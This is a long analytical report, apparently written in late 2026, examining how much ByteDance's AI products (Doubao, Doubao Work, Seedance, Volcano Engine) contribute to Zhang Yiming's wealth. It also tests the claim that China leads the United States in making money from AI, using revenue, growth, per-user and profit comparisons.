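Over a longer period, ByteDance's profit and value rose together. The average valuation Bloomberg used to estimate Zhang's fortune was $365 billion in March 2025, about 11 times ByteDance's 2024 profit. By September 2026 it was about $558 billion, or 13 times the 2025 profit. If the ratio had stayed at 11, higher profit alone would have raised the valuation to about $465 billion. So about half of the increase came from higher profit, and the other half from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. If the 2025 profit is replaced with double the profit for the first half of 2026, the share of the increase due to profit falls to 40%.

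ByteDance's profit came from advertising and shopping, which rely on its older recommendation algorithms. Generative AI was costing the company money in 2025, so it explains little of the part of Zhang's increase in wealth that came from profit. It could explain much of the rest, but so could the end of the TikTok dispute.

Optimism about AI is even less necessary to explain ByteDance's own share price. The company raised its buyback price by 20% in the year to autumn 2026, while its revenue grew by about 30%. Investors who thought the fall in profit was temporary could have accepted that price without expecting Doubao to do exceptionally well.

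Tencent publishes its operating profit excluding the effect of its AI products. That figure rose 8% to CNY 83.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经. A similar figure from ByteDance would show how much its chatbot and video generator were costing and whether its older business was still becoming more profitable. It wouldn't show how much generative AI was adding to advertising sales on Douyin and TikTok, which may be where ByteDance earns most from it.

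## How widely ByteDance's AI products are used and what they earn

ByteDance has China's most popular chatbot, Doubao, but earns very little from it. Most of its AI revenue comes from businesses, which pay for its video generator, Seedance, and other models sold through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) reports that by July ByteDance's large-model business was bringing in about $4 billion a year. That is under 2% of the company's annual revenue, based on its pace in the first half of 2026.

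The available evidence on these products consists of user counts, token volumes and sales figures. User counts measure how many people open a product, but not whether they pay or what it costs to serve them. Token volumes measure how much text the models read and write, in chunks called tokens, so they are a better guide to computing costs than to income. Sales figures are the most useful for judging what AI adds to Zhang's fortune, but nearly all of them are full-year rates calculated from recent sales, so one good month can make a young business look bigger than it is.

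| Product | What it does | Reported use | Revenue at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | chatbot for the public | over 200 million people a day | under $55 million (first half of 2026) |
| Doubao Work | agent for office tasks | over 8 million people a day | over $300 million from businesses (November 2026) |
| Seedance | video generator | not reported | about $2 billion (mid-2026) |
| All large models, including Seedance | – | 180 trillion tokens a day | about $4 billion (July 2026) |

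### Doubao

Doubao had more than 300 million monthly users in June 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people were using it daily by September. The Chinese business outlet LatePost had already reported over 200 million daily users for the first half of the year, so it is unclear how much Doubao grew over the summer.

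For comparison, the data firm QuestMobile estimates that all of China's AI-native apps together had 499 million monthly users in May, 85% more than a year earlier (TechNode's *QuestMobile*, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, about three in five of those users used Doubao, and many of them probably also used a rival's chatbot.

Doubao earns very little for an app of its size. It made less than CNY 1 million (about $150,000) a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, LatePost reported. People bought about CNY 10 million of goods a day through the chatbot.

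Doubao's computing costs were far higher than its reported revenue. LatePost roughly estimated them at tens of millions of yuan a day as of May, according to now財經's *字節跳動丨豆包傳每日收入不足百萬 重心轉企業服務*, a summary on a Hong Kong finance site. LatePost based the estimate on Volcano Engine's public prices, the profit margin on Doubao's models and how people use it. A typical user's 15 to 20 minutes of text chat costs only a few hundredths of a yuan. Reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video chat can cost several times to dozens of times as much.

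LatePost also wrote that Seedance's revenue of just over CNY 1 billion a month almost covered Doubao's computing costs. Those costs must therefore have been around CNY 35 million a day, or about 2.6 US cents per daily user. This was at least 35 times what Doubao earned.

At that rate, Doubao's computing would cost about $1.9 billion a year. This is a large loss for one app, but it can't be the main reason for ByteDance's falling profit. Rising costs cut the company's profit by $6 billion to $9 billion in the first half of 2026, while half a year of Doubao's computing would cost less than $1 billion.

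ByteDance began charging for some of Doubao's features on June 24. *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest* (Zhang Weilan, 2026) links to a report on the new subscription tier, Doubao Pro, which uses the newer Doubao 2.1 models and can carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. LatePost's revenue figure predates the launch, so Doubao may earn considerably more now.

ByteDance doesn't appear to have published a subscriber count. At an assumed average price of CNY 50 a month, Doubao would need about 21 million subscribers, or one in ten of its daily users, to cover its computing costs. It would need more if subscribers used the expensive features heavily. That would be hard in China, where people have rarely been willing to pay for online services.

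The company has since put more of its effort into business customers. According to LatePost, it began moving AI resources away from consumer products like Doubao after its executives visited Anthropic, the American AI company. In September it was cutting a Doubao product team of about 50 people roughly in half.

ByteDance is still developing consumer products, though. On November 24 the Doubao team let invited users test Xiaodou, a separate personal assistant, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026). Twelve days earlier, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans AI assistant similar to Meta’s Muse* (2026) had said that ByteDance would launch such an assistant within weeks, probably referring to Xiaodou.

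### Doubao Work

Doubao Work, an agent for office tasks, launched on August 25, two months after Doubao Pro. It is closely connected to Lark, ByteDance's workplace messaging and document software. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* describes the launch as part of a wider turn toward office products, after Chinese internet companies spent billions of yuan attracting consumers to their chatbots.

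Within three months of its launch, Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users, and its business customers were paying at a rate of over CNY 2 billion (about $300 million) a year. Both figures come from ByteDance and were reported by 李 (2026) in *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*. That is about CNY 250 a year per daily user, compared with less than CNY 2 for Doubao. Doubao Work has about 4% as many daily users as Doubao but brings in at least five times as much money.

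Doubao Work's main rival is Tencent's WorkBuddy, which had more than 10 million daily users in early November. According to 财新网's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026), WorkBuddy has more users but Doubao Work is better at making money. Published sales figures, however, suggest that WorkBuddy is better at making money. Its revenue has passed $500 million a year, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*.

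The two figures are not quite comparable. Tencent extrapolated from its latest seven days of sales, so a week with several large orders would inflate its number. ByteDance counted only recurring revenue from businesses, which leaves out individual subscribers. But $200 million is a large gap for these differences to explain, so Doubao Work was probably behind on revenue too.

### Seedance

Seedance's first versions were not a success. According to people in the industry cited in 36氪's *揭秘字节 Seedance* (2026), versions 1.0 and 1.5 ranked about fourth in the world and trailed Kling, a model from ByteDance's Chinese competitor Kuaishou. One of them thought Kling had once held almost 80% of the market.

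Zeng Yan, the researcher in charge of Seedance, wanted to make the next version much larger, with at least 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Some colleagues thought 100 billion would be safer because computing power for training was scarce. Zeng got the resources, and Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026.

Demand for Jimeng, ByteDance's app for making images and video, was so high over the Chinese New Year holiday that users sometimes waited ten hours for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds. They could pay to move up the queue. A strategist at another large technology company estimated Jimeng's revenue at CNY 140 million in March and CNY 210 million to 220 million (over $30 million) in April, nearly all of it from Seedance 2.0.

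Businesses soon became the main customers. In April, Volcano Engine began selling full access to Seedance 2.0 to businesses that committed to spending at least CNY 10 million (about $1.5 million) in a year. They could generate many videos at once and use the likenesses of real people who had consented. Zhou Zhipeng, who co-founded a studio that makes AI dramas, told 36氪 that the price was reasonable for a leading studio. The difficulty was being tied to one supplier for a year, when a better model might appear at any time.

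LatePost reported that Seedance was earning about $2 billion a year by mid-2026 and that its growth had recently slowed. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, told 36氪 that Seedance accounts for more than half of Volcano's 2026 revenue from selling access to models. Both statements are roughly consistent with the $4 billion for the whole large-model business.

Seedance also seems to be very profitable to run. LatePost put its gross margin at about 70%, meaning servers and computing cost CNY 3 for every CNY 10 of sales. Several people in the industry told 36氪 they estimated it at 90%. Tan said the real figure was not that high, but a supplier has good reason to understate its margin while customers are negotiating prices. At 70%, sales of $2 billion would produce a gross profit of $1.4 billion.

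Gross margin leaves out the cost of developing the model. LatePost's sources estimate that one complete training run costs several hundred million yuan, less than Seedance earns in a month. But ByteDance also pays for failed experiments, researchers and data. More than 1,000 people evaluate data for Seedance alone, while a leading start-up in the field might have a few dozen.

### Copyright and sales abroad

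In February, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter because Seedance 2.0 could generate the studios' characters. They signed a global memorandum of understanding on August 17. When ByteDance later released Seedance 2.5, the MPA acknowledged the company's progress in protecting copyright, according to 凤凰网's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026). Disney also agreed with TikTok in August to let creators use characters and clips from hundreds of Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars titles.

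By early November, half of Seedance's revenue came from outside China, and foreign revenue had grown almost fivefold in six months. 凤凰网 credits the copyright agreements with much of that growth. They probably helped, but they covered less than half of those six months, and foreign sales started from a low base. If Chinese sales hadn't changed, Seedance's total revenue would have grown by about two thirds.

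*Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三* (李, 2026) gives the same figures. Both reports attribute them to someone close to Volcano Engine, possibly the same person, so the second report adds little confirmation.

Some foreign customers use Seedance through other companies. The American start-up Higgsfield has no video model of its own and sells access to several, including Seedance, Kling and Google's Veo. In August it was advertising a week of unlimited use of Seedance 2.5 before the model was available there, according to 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*. Customers like these could easily switch if another model became better.

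Internet companies are Seedance's biggest customers in China. Tencent is in the top three, although it competes with ByteDance in almost everything else, and the video site Bilibili is in the top ten. Businesses outside the internet sector, such as manufacturers, retailers and hospitals, make up more than a quarter of customers but probably a smaller share of revenue.

### Volcano Engine and charging by the token

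Volcano Engine runs ByteDance's models on its own servers and lets other companies connect their software to them. It charges each customer for the tokens its software sends to a model and the tokens the model generates in response. Generated tokens usually cost more.

Suppose a company wants summaries of 10,000 customer calls. Each transcript has 5,000 tokens and each summary has 500, so the model reads 50 million tokens and writes 5 million. At CNY 2 per million tokens read and CNY 10 per million written (illustrative prices, not Volcano's), the company would pay CNY 100 to have the transcripts read and CNY 50 to have the summaries written, for a total of CNY 150, or about $22.

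In June 2026, customers and ByteDance's own products were putting 180 trillion tokens a day through the Doubao models. *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026) reports that the figure was 120 billion in May 2024, which makes the increase 1,500-fold in two years. Volume grew more than tenfold in the latest year alone, according to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

Token volumes can rise without new customers because agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. One person's request can set off as much work as Tan showed when he introduced the Doubao 2.1 Pro model in June, when more than 500 agents built a 3D city together and called software tools over a thousand times.

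Revenue per token is very low. At 180 trillion tokens a day, the models would process about 66 quadrillion in a year, so $4 billion in revenue works out to about 6 US cents per million tokens. Paying customers must pay more than this on average, since the total presumably includes tokens used by Doubao's 200 million daily users, most of whom pay nothing. The token volume is therefore a poor guide to how much Volcano sells.

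Volcano had 49.5% of China's market for AI models sold through public clouds, and more than 1.1 million businesses and individual developers as users, according to *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026). But in October the research firm IDC ranked Alibaba's cloud business first, with 46.6%. IDC counted only language models. Both figures could be right if Volcano's 49.5% also covered video and image models, since Seedance brings in much of Volcano's revenue.

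Volcano leads the Chinese market for AI in car cockpits with a 45% share, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026), but the market is small. It was worth CNY 710 million in the first half of 2026, so Volcano's share was about CNY 320 million ($48 million).

Language models are hard to profit from in China because customers can choose between several similar ones. Prices collapsed after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and Volcano competed mainly on value for money. It could demand a CNY 10 million commitment for Seedance 2.0 because no rival model was as good. If another company catches up, the price and the margin will probably fall as they did for language models.

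The $4 billion allows a rough estimate of what AI sales might add to Zhang's fortune. If investors valued the AI business at 20 times its yearly revenue, an assumed and fairly generous multiple, it would be worth $80 billion. Zhang's 21% stake would be worth about $15 billion after Bloomberg's 10% discount, nearly a third of the $48 billion he gained on Bloomberg's index between March 2025 and September 2026. At 10 times revenue, his stake would be worth less than a sixth of that gain.

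### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance is developing its own chips for inference, which means running a trained model. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) mentions the project, citing The Information, but gives no date or performance figures.

A company trains a model only occasionally but runs it every time someone asks a question, so for a popular free product, running the model (inference) costs more than training it. Assuming ByteDance's own chips cut inference costs by a third, Doubao's computing bill would fall by over $600 million a year, and Seedance's gross margin would rise from 70% to 80%. These figures exclude the high cost of designing and making the chips, which ByteDance would have to pay years before it saved anything.

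Inference chips wouldn't necessarily help ByteDance train better models. According to 36氪, ByteDance's American competitors train video models on large clusters of Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, while the Seedance team has used weaker chips and tried to compensate with better data and model design.

### What Douyin and TikTok contribute

Douyin helps Doubao most by sending it users. A commentary published on 钛媒体 attributes the chatbot's popularity more to traffic from Douyin, a large advertising budget and free access than to the quality of the model. An independent start-up would have to buy that traffic. Analysts in Zhang Weilan's article, including Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, see distribution as ByteDance's advantage.

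Douyin and TikTok also provide the cash that lets ByteDance lose almost $2 billion a year on computing for Doubao. Advertising and shopping on the two apps earn many times that amount.

The evidence that ByteDance's apps provide useful training data is weaker. The same 钛媒体 commentary says Seedance is good because ByteDance has so many videos from Douyin and TikTok. But a person familiar with the project told 36氪 that the team used almost no data from Douyin. Instead, it bought a lot of professional film and television footage and used language models to break it down into scripts and shots. It also recorded video games to teach the model about movement. 36氪's account is probably right about Seedance, because it is more detailed and its source is closer to the work. ByteDance may still use data from its apps for other models.

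AI can in turn raise the apps' income. Douyin and Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, have been promoting AI-made dramas more. This encourages studios to make more of them, and many buy Seedance to do it. The extra dramas keep people watching, so ByteDance can show more ads, and the studios also pay to promote their work on its apps.

Suppose a studio spends CNY 100,000 on Seedance to make a drama and CNY 300,000 promoting it on Douyin (both sums are invented). ByteDance would count the first sum as AI revenue and the second as advertising, though it might have received neither without Seedance. But the studio might instead have filmed a drama with actors and still spent some of the advertising money on Douyin.

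Sales figures for AI products could therefore greatly understate what generative AI is worth to ByteDance. If it raised the company's total revenue by 1%, that would add about $2.4 billion a year, more than Seedance was earning in mid-2026. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the effect is 1%, 5% or close to nothing. The loop also makes Seedance's sales look slightly less independent, since some customers use it partly because ByteDance's apps promote what they make.

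### Zhang's target for the AI team

On November 11, 2026, Bloomberg reported remarks Zhang had made at a recent meeting of ByteDance's whole AI team. He said the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not match the most advanced models until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. The Chinese news site The Paper heard the same from several of its own sources, according to 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026). The remark is therefore fairly well supported, though no recording or transcript is public.

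Reports about ByteDance's share buyback soon gave another version. Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Στα 400 δισ. δολάρια η αποτίμηση της ByteDance*, cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Zhang had asked the team to match the leading American laboratories within three years. Three years from November 2026 is November 2029, so the Bloomberg report probably refers to the same meeting.

The three-year version, however, is a deadline, while "2029 or 2030 at the earliest" is a forecast with no latest date. To meet the deadline, ByteDance would have to catch up at about the earliest time Zhang considers possible, so an investor who reads only about the three-year target could easily be too optimistic.

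Zhang named the shortage of training data as the most pressing problem. 第一财经 reports only that ByteDance's dataset for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, is still smaller than those of the top foreign companies. The 钛媒体 commentary says it is "several orders of magnitude" smaller. That would mean at least a hundred times smaller, which is hard to believe because ByteDance's models are among the best in China. ByteDance is reportedly also pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, about 50 times the size Zeng proposed for Seedance 2.0.

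ByteDance has ruled out distillation, which many developers use to catch up faster by training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In July Zhang told the Seed division not to rely on it, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of training, defended the policy on December 5, saying that companies that take shortcuts now may find it hard to reach the upper limits of intelligence, according to 王's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026). A good argument for the policy is that a model trained mainly on another's answers is unlikely to overtake it. But without distillation, ByteDance has to buy, make and clean far more data itself.

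On November 12, Doubao Work added models from three Chinese competitors, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and DeepSeek, alongside ByteDance's own. This makes the product more useful, and ByteDance still collects the subscription. But ByteDance may have to pay for some of those models, and customers can easily compare them with Doubao's. Until ByteDance has a language model that is clearly better than these, it will find it hard to charge for one as it does for Seedance.

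## The claim that China leads in making money from AI

On the day Bloomberg reported that Zhang was Asia's richest person, China's state-run Global Times published an article linking his rise to "China's AI monetization edge". Monetization means earning revenue from a product, whether or not it makes a profit. If the claim is that Chinese companies earn more from AI than American ones, it is wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone take in about six times as much as the whole Chinese industry, even on a generous count of Chinese sales. A narrower claim, that ByteDance is better at selling AI than most of its Chinese rivals, is much better supported.

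### What the analysts said

Lian Jye Su of Omdia credited Zhang personally. Su told Bloomberg, in remarks Burleigh also quotes, that Zhang "plays his cards right", had stayed on course and had kept putting more money into AI. In the quoted remarks, Su praised Zhang's strategy but did not say how much of that money had been earned back.

Free Malaysia Today reported that Amy Lin, an analyst at Capital Securities in Shanghai, attributed the June jump in ByteDance's valuation to strong fundamentals and the success of apps such as Doubao in China, and expected little harm from the changes to TikTok's US business. But Doubao was earning very little, so it could raise the valuation only through investors' expectations of later earnings. Ke Yan of DZT Research instead emphasized the end of the TikTok dispute. Bloomberg's calculation fits Yan's explanation better, because about 60% of the June increase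 in Zhang's fortune came from the lower discount for political risk.

None of these three compared China with other countries. The comparison comes from the Global Times article, in which Zhang Weilan quotes the Chinese commentators Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, and Xiang Ligang, director-general of the Beijing-based Information Consumption Alliance.

Tian said ByteDance's strengths in content distribution and recommendation, along with its large number of users, gave it an advantage in distributing AI products, which let Seedance become a business with real cash flow. He said making money from AI in practice now matters more than the size of a model or the number of fundraising rounds. Xiang said Zhang's advantage came from computing power, algorithms, hundreds of millions of users and knowing how to make money from technology.

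Xiang concluded that ByteDance has an edge over many other AI companies. That could be true even if ByteDance were far behind OpenAI, as long as it was ahead of Tencent and a dozen start-ups. Zhang Weilan quotes nobody who disagrees with the two analysts, and doesn't quote either of them as saying that China is ahead of the United States. The headline's claim is therefore broader than anything they are on record as saying.

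The article also gives no AI revenue figure and no comparison with an American company. Its figures for ByteDance, including a 27% rise in profit, are company totals for 2025. It does not mention The Information's report a day earlier that profit fell in the first half of 2026 as AI spending grew.

### From Zhang's fortune to a Chinese edge

The argument in the article has roughly five steps:

1. ByteDance's rising value made Zhang the richest person in Asia.
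2. AI products raised that value.
3. Those products bring in real cash.
4. ByteDance built them on strengths in distribution, data and user numbers, which Chinese technology companies in general share.
5. China therefore has an edge in making money from AI.

ByteDance's rising value made Zhang richer, but it explains only half of the change at the top of the ranking. The other half came from a fall in Gautam Adani's fortune as Indian shares dropped, which is not evidence about Chinese AI.

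AI products probably did raise ByteDance's value, though nobody has measured by how much. A rough estimate can start from Kling, the Kuaishou video generator that ByteDance's Seedance has overtaken. Kling was raising money in June at a valuation of $18 billion before the new investment, according to 钟 (2026), in *字节跳动 Seedance 2.0 视频生成模型月营收已超 10 亿元，仍在爬升期*. If Seedance were worth twice as much, which is only an assumption, it would make up $36 billion of ByteDance's value. Zhang's share of that would be about $7 billion after Bloomberg's 10% discount, or a seventh of what he gained between March 2025 and September 2026.

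Tian's point about real cash is fair for Seedance, which sells for much more than it costs to run. But ByteDance's AI sales cover only a small part of its planned spending on data centers and chips, so the AI program as a whole can use far more cash than Seedance produces.

Seedance also fits poorly with Tian's view that monetization now matters more than model size, because it started to sell well only after ByteDance had decided to make the model much larger. Investors also still value AI companies for their potential. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has the seventh-largest fortune on the Hurun China Rich List, although his company has not fully commercialized its models.

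Not every Chinese AI company has the strengths that Tian and Xiang describe, and some American ones do. Tencent and Alibaba have enormous audiences, yet the fortunes of their co-founders, Ma Huateng and Jack Ma, fell over the year in which Zhang's rose. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax have no app like Douyin to send them users. Microsoft can offer its AI assistant, Copilot, to businesses that already use its office software. Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats by the summer, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026). Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that daily use then grew by almost half in a single quarter.

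The weakest step in the argument is the last, from one man's fortune to a national lead. Founders' fortunes are a poor measure of a country's success in selling AI, because they depend on how much of a company its founder has kept. Even by that measure, the United States would be far ahead. Michael Dell, whose company sells servers for AI, gained about $122 billion in the year to September 2026, more than Zhang's entire fortune. Burleigh links this gain to sales of those servers, which rose 757% to $16.1 billion in one quarter. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had $293 billion.

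Zhang Weilan also mentions fortunes from chips and robots, which Tian sees as part of a wider repricing of Chinese technology. Cambricon, the AI chip designer, passed a market value of 1 trillion yuan in June. The article gives its founder's fortune as 17.8 billion yuan, which is probably about a tenth of the true figure, as Hurun estimated 205 billion yuan. Cambricon's success shows that Chinese companies are buying Chinese chips, partly because US rules keep out the best foreign ones, but it doesn't show that they earn more than American companies from the AI that runs on those chips.

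### Total AI revenue

An edge could mean higher revenue, faster growth, more revenue per user or higher profit. The difference is clearest for total revenue.

Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to a filing described by EconoTimes (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). ByteDance's $4 billion in AI revenue was the most that any Chinese company had publicly claimed by July, according to Stanciuc (*ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, 2026).

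The table gives each company's annualized revenue. For Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, this is four times the latest reported quarterly figure.

| Company | What the figure covers | Yearly rate, $ billion | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | all revenue | 81 | 46% in the third quarter |
| OpenAI | all revenue | 50 | none in October and November |
| Microsoft | Azure, including services without AI | 133 | 48% in a year |
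| Google | Google Cloud, including services without AI | 99 | 82% in a year |
| Alibaba | AI-related products | 10.7 | more than doubled in a year |
| Alibaba | AI labs and apps | 2.6 | 51% in a year |
| ByteDance | large-model business | 4 | not reported |
| Tencent | its office agent WorkBuddy | over 0.5 | not reported |

The Microsoft and Google figures are too broad to compare with ByteDance's. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, took in $33.2 billion in the September quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*), but that includes revenue from renting out computing power for ordinary websites and databases. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports Azure's growth but doesn't separate out AI. The same problem applies to Google Cloud, which took in $24.8 billion in the June quarter (Moyo, 2026, *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud*).

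Adding the cloud companies to the AI developers would also count some money twice. When a customer pays OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on computing at Microsoft, both companies record revenue, but only one customer outside the industry has paid. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), although the German site labels the article as AI-assisted, so the figure needs some caution. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed growth that comes from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" on the company's October earnings call. If the $10 billion is right and was mostly for Azure, OpenAI alone provided nearly a third of Azure's revenue.

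Alibaba's figures have a similar problem. Its AI-related products brought in CNY 17.9 billion ($2.7 billion) in the September quarter, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Annualized, that is well over twice ByteDance's rate, which seems to contradict Stanciuc. But the figure evidently includes rented computing power, since Alibaba says part of the growth came from AI labs that train and run their models on its cloud. Alibaba's unit for AI labs and apps, which develops the Qwen models and sells Qwen to consumers and offices, is probably the closest match to ByteDance's large-model business. It brought in CNY 4.4 billion in the quarter, or about $2.6 billion a year. By that comparison ByteDance leads in China, as Xiang's remark suggests.

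EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and two other Chinese companies earned an estimated $11 billion a year from AI, compared with $105 billion for the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The article doesn't name the source of the estimate. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Alibaba's accounts, because it leaves only $7 billion for the five companies other than ByteDance, less than Alibaba alone reports for AI-related products.

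A more generous count adds ByteDance's $4 billion, all $10.7 billion of Alibaba's AI-related products, and $6.7 billion for the AI models of all Chinese companies except ByteDance. The last figure is the Rhodium Group's estimate for all of China's AI models, also $10.7 billion, minus ByteDance's part. The total is $21.4 billion, which probably counts some of Alibaba's sales twice. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $131 billion, about six times as much. Even if ByteDance's AI sales had doubled since July, the ratio would still be about five.

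Even if Z.ai, MiniMax or Moonshot earned the entire $6.7 billion that Rhodium estimates, it would have less than a seventh of OpenAI's revenue. That sum covers all three start-ups, as well as DeepSeek, Tencent and at least part of Alibaba.

### Growth

Chinese companies could be growing faster than their much larger rivals. A small business can multiply its sales more easily than a large one, and some Chinese products have done so. Seedance's foreign revenue grew almost fivefold in six months. Revenue from Alibaba's AI-related products has at least doubled year over year for 13 quarters in a row.

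The American developers were also growing very fast, despite their size. Anthropic's revenue rose 46% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, apparently compared with the quarter before, according to Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026). If so, it added about $5.3 billion in quarterly revenue in three months, more than ByteDance's AI business was bringing in over a whole year.

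OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that sales to businesses doubled from the previous quarter. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its internal projections. Anthropic has warned investors that its own growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

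The cloud businesses are easier to compare, because Alibaba, Microsoft and Google all report year-on-year growth. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% in the September quarter, slightly more than Azure's 48% but less than the 82% Google Cloud reported for the June quarter. Alibaba is growing from a much lower base than either.

That may not last. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects its cloud business to grow between 30% and 45% next year, citing new export controls on computing power and uncertain supplies. Wu also said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for building data centers. The company still aims for more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. Microsoft's Azure passed $100 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2026, according to Xinhua.

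### What Chinese users pay

The claim of a Chinese edge is weakest on revenue per user. In the first half of 2026, Doubao was earning less than $55 million a year from more than 300 million monthly users, or at most 18 cents each. ChatGPT's larger audience explains only a small part of the gap in revenue. If OpenAI had a billion users, an assumed round number, its $50 billion in revenue would come to $50 a year per user.

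That comparison is slightly unfair, because OpenAI's revenue includes sales to businesses. Dividing all of ByteDance's AI revenue by Doubao's monthly users gives about $13 per user. OpenAI would still earn nearly four times as much per user, or twice as much if it had two billion users.

Chinese consumers have been unwilling to pay for online services, and Free Malaysia Today describes ByteDance's plan to charge for Doubao as rare in the country. Competition makes charging harder, because many users could switch to a free rival that is about as good if Doubao charged for ordinary questions. Yicai Global describes a costly push for users, which probably also made people more used to free chatbots.

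Businesses are more willing to pay, as Doubao Work's sales show. Alibaba's Accio, an AI assistant for companies that trade across borders, had 100,000 paying business customers in the September quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to 程 (2026), *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*. Reluctance to pay is therefore mainly a problem with consumer chatbots, and it could ease if agents begin to save people a lot of work.

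Microsoft already sells office AI on a much larger scale. Assuming an average price of only $12 per seat per month, its 30 million Copilot seats alone would bring in $4.3 billion a year, slightly more than ByteDance's whole AI business.

China's large audience is clearly an advantage for Douyin, because showing videos and ads to one more person costs very little. But a chatbot has to compute every answer, and 饶 points out that more users and harder tasks raise costs, so a growing audience doesn't necessarily bring profit. If another 100 million people used Doubao every day without paying, its computing bill would rise by almost $1 billion a year at the current cost per user.

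ByteDance could still make money from those users by later selling them subscriptions, showing them ads or taking commissions on their purchases. Douyin also took time to become profitable, and the computing cost of each answer may fall. Low prices and a huge free audience might then prove a good investment, but for now they are one reason Chinese companies earn less from AI.

### Chinese models abroad

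Chinese AI companies could avoid the low prices at home by selling abroad, where their models are popular with developers. But the companies often don't get paid when those developers use their models. DeepSeek and Z.ai let anyone download some of their models, so other companies can run them on their own servers and charge for access.

EconoTimes gives figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose a model and a company to run it. Over 24 hours in mid-September, outside companies handled about 75% of the traffic for Z.ai's GLM-5 and about 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If every provider charged the same price, Z.ai would have received about $25 of every $100 that developers spent on GLM-5 there. The figures cover only one day on one marketplace and exclude customers who buy directly from Z.ai, but they show how a Chinese model can be widely used while much of the revenue goes to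 other companies.

ByteDance does better with Seedance, which it doesn't give away. Foreign customers have to buy access from ByteDance or from a company that pays ByteDance, and they provide half of Seedance's revenue. Video generation is the most convincing case of a Chinese company turning a technical lead into foreign sales, but it is a small part of the AI market. Seedance's revenue of about $2 billion a year is less than 2% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

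### Profit

High revenue is worth little to shareholders if it costs even more to produce. OpenAI, for example, had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp, or $1.09 for every dollar of sales. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's view that the company is still far from profitable. The Global Times could have made a reasonable case if it had compared ByteDance only with OpenAI and counted ByteDance's advertising profit.

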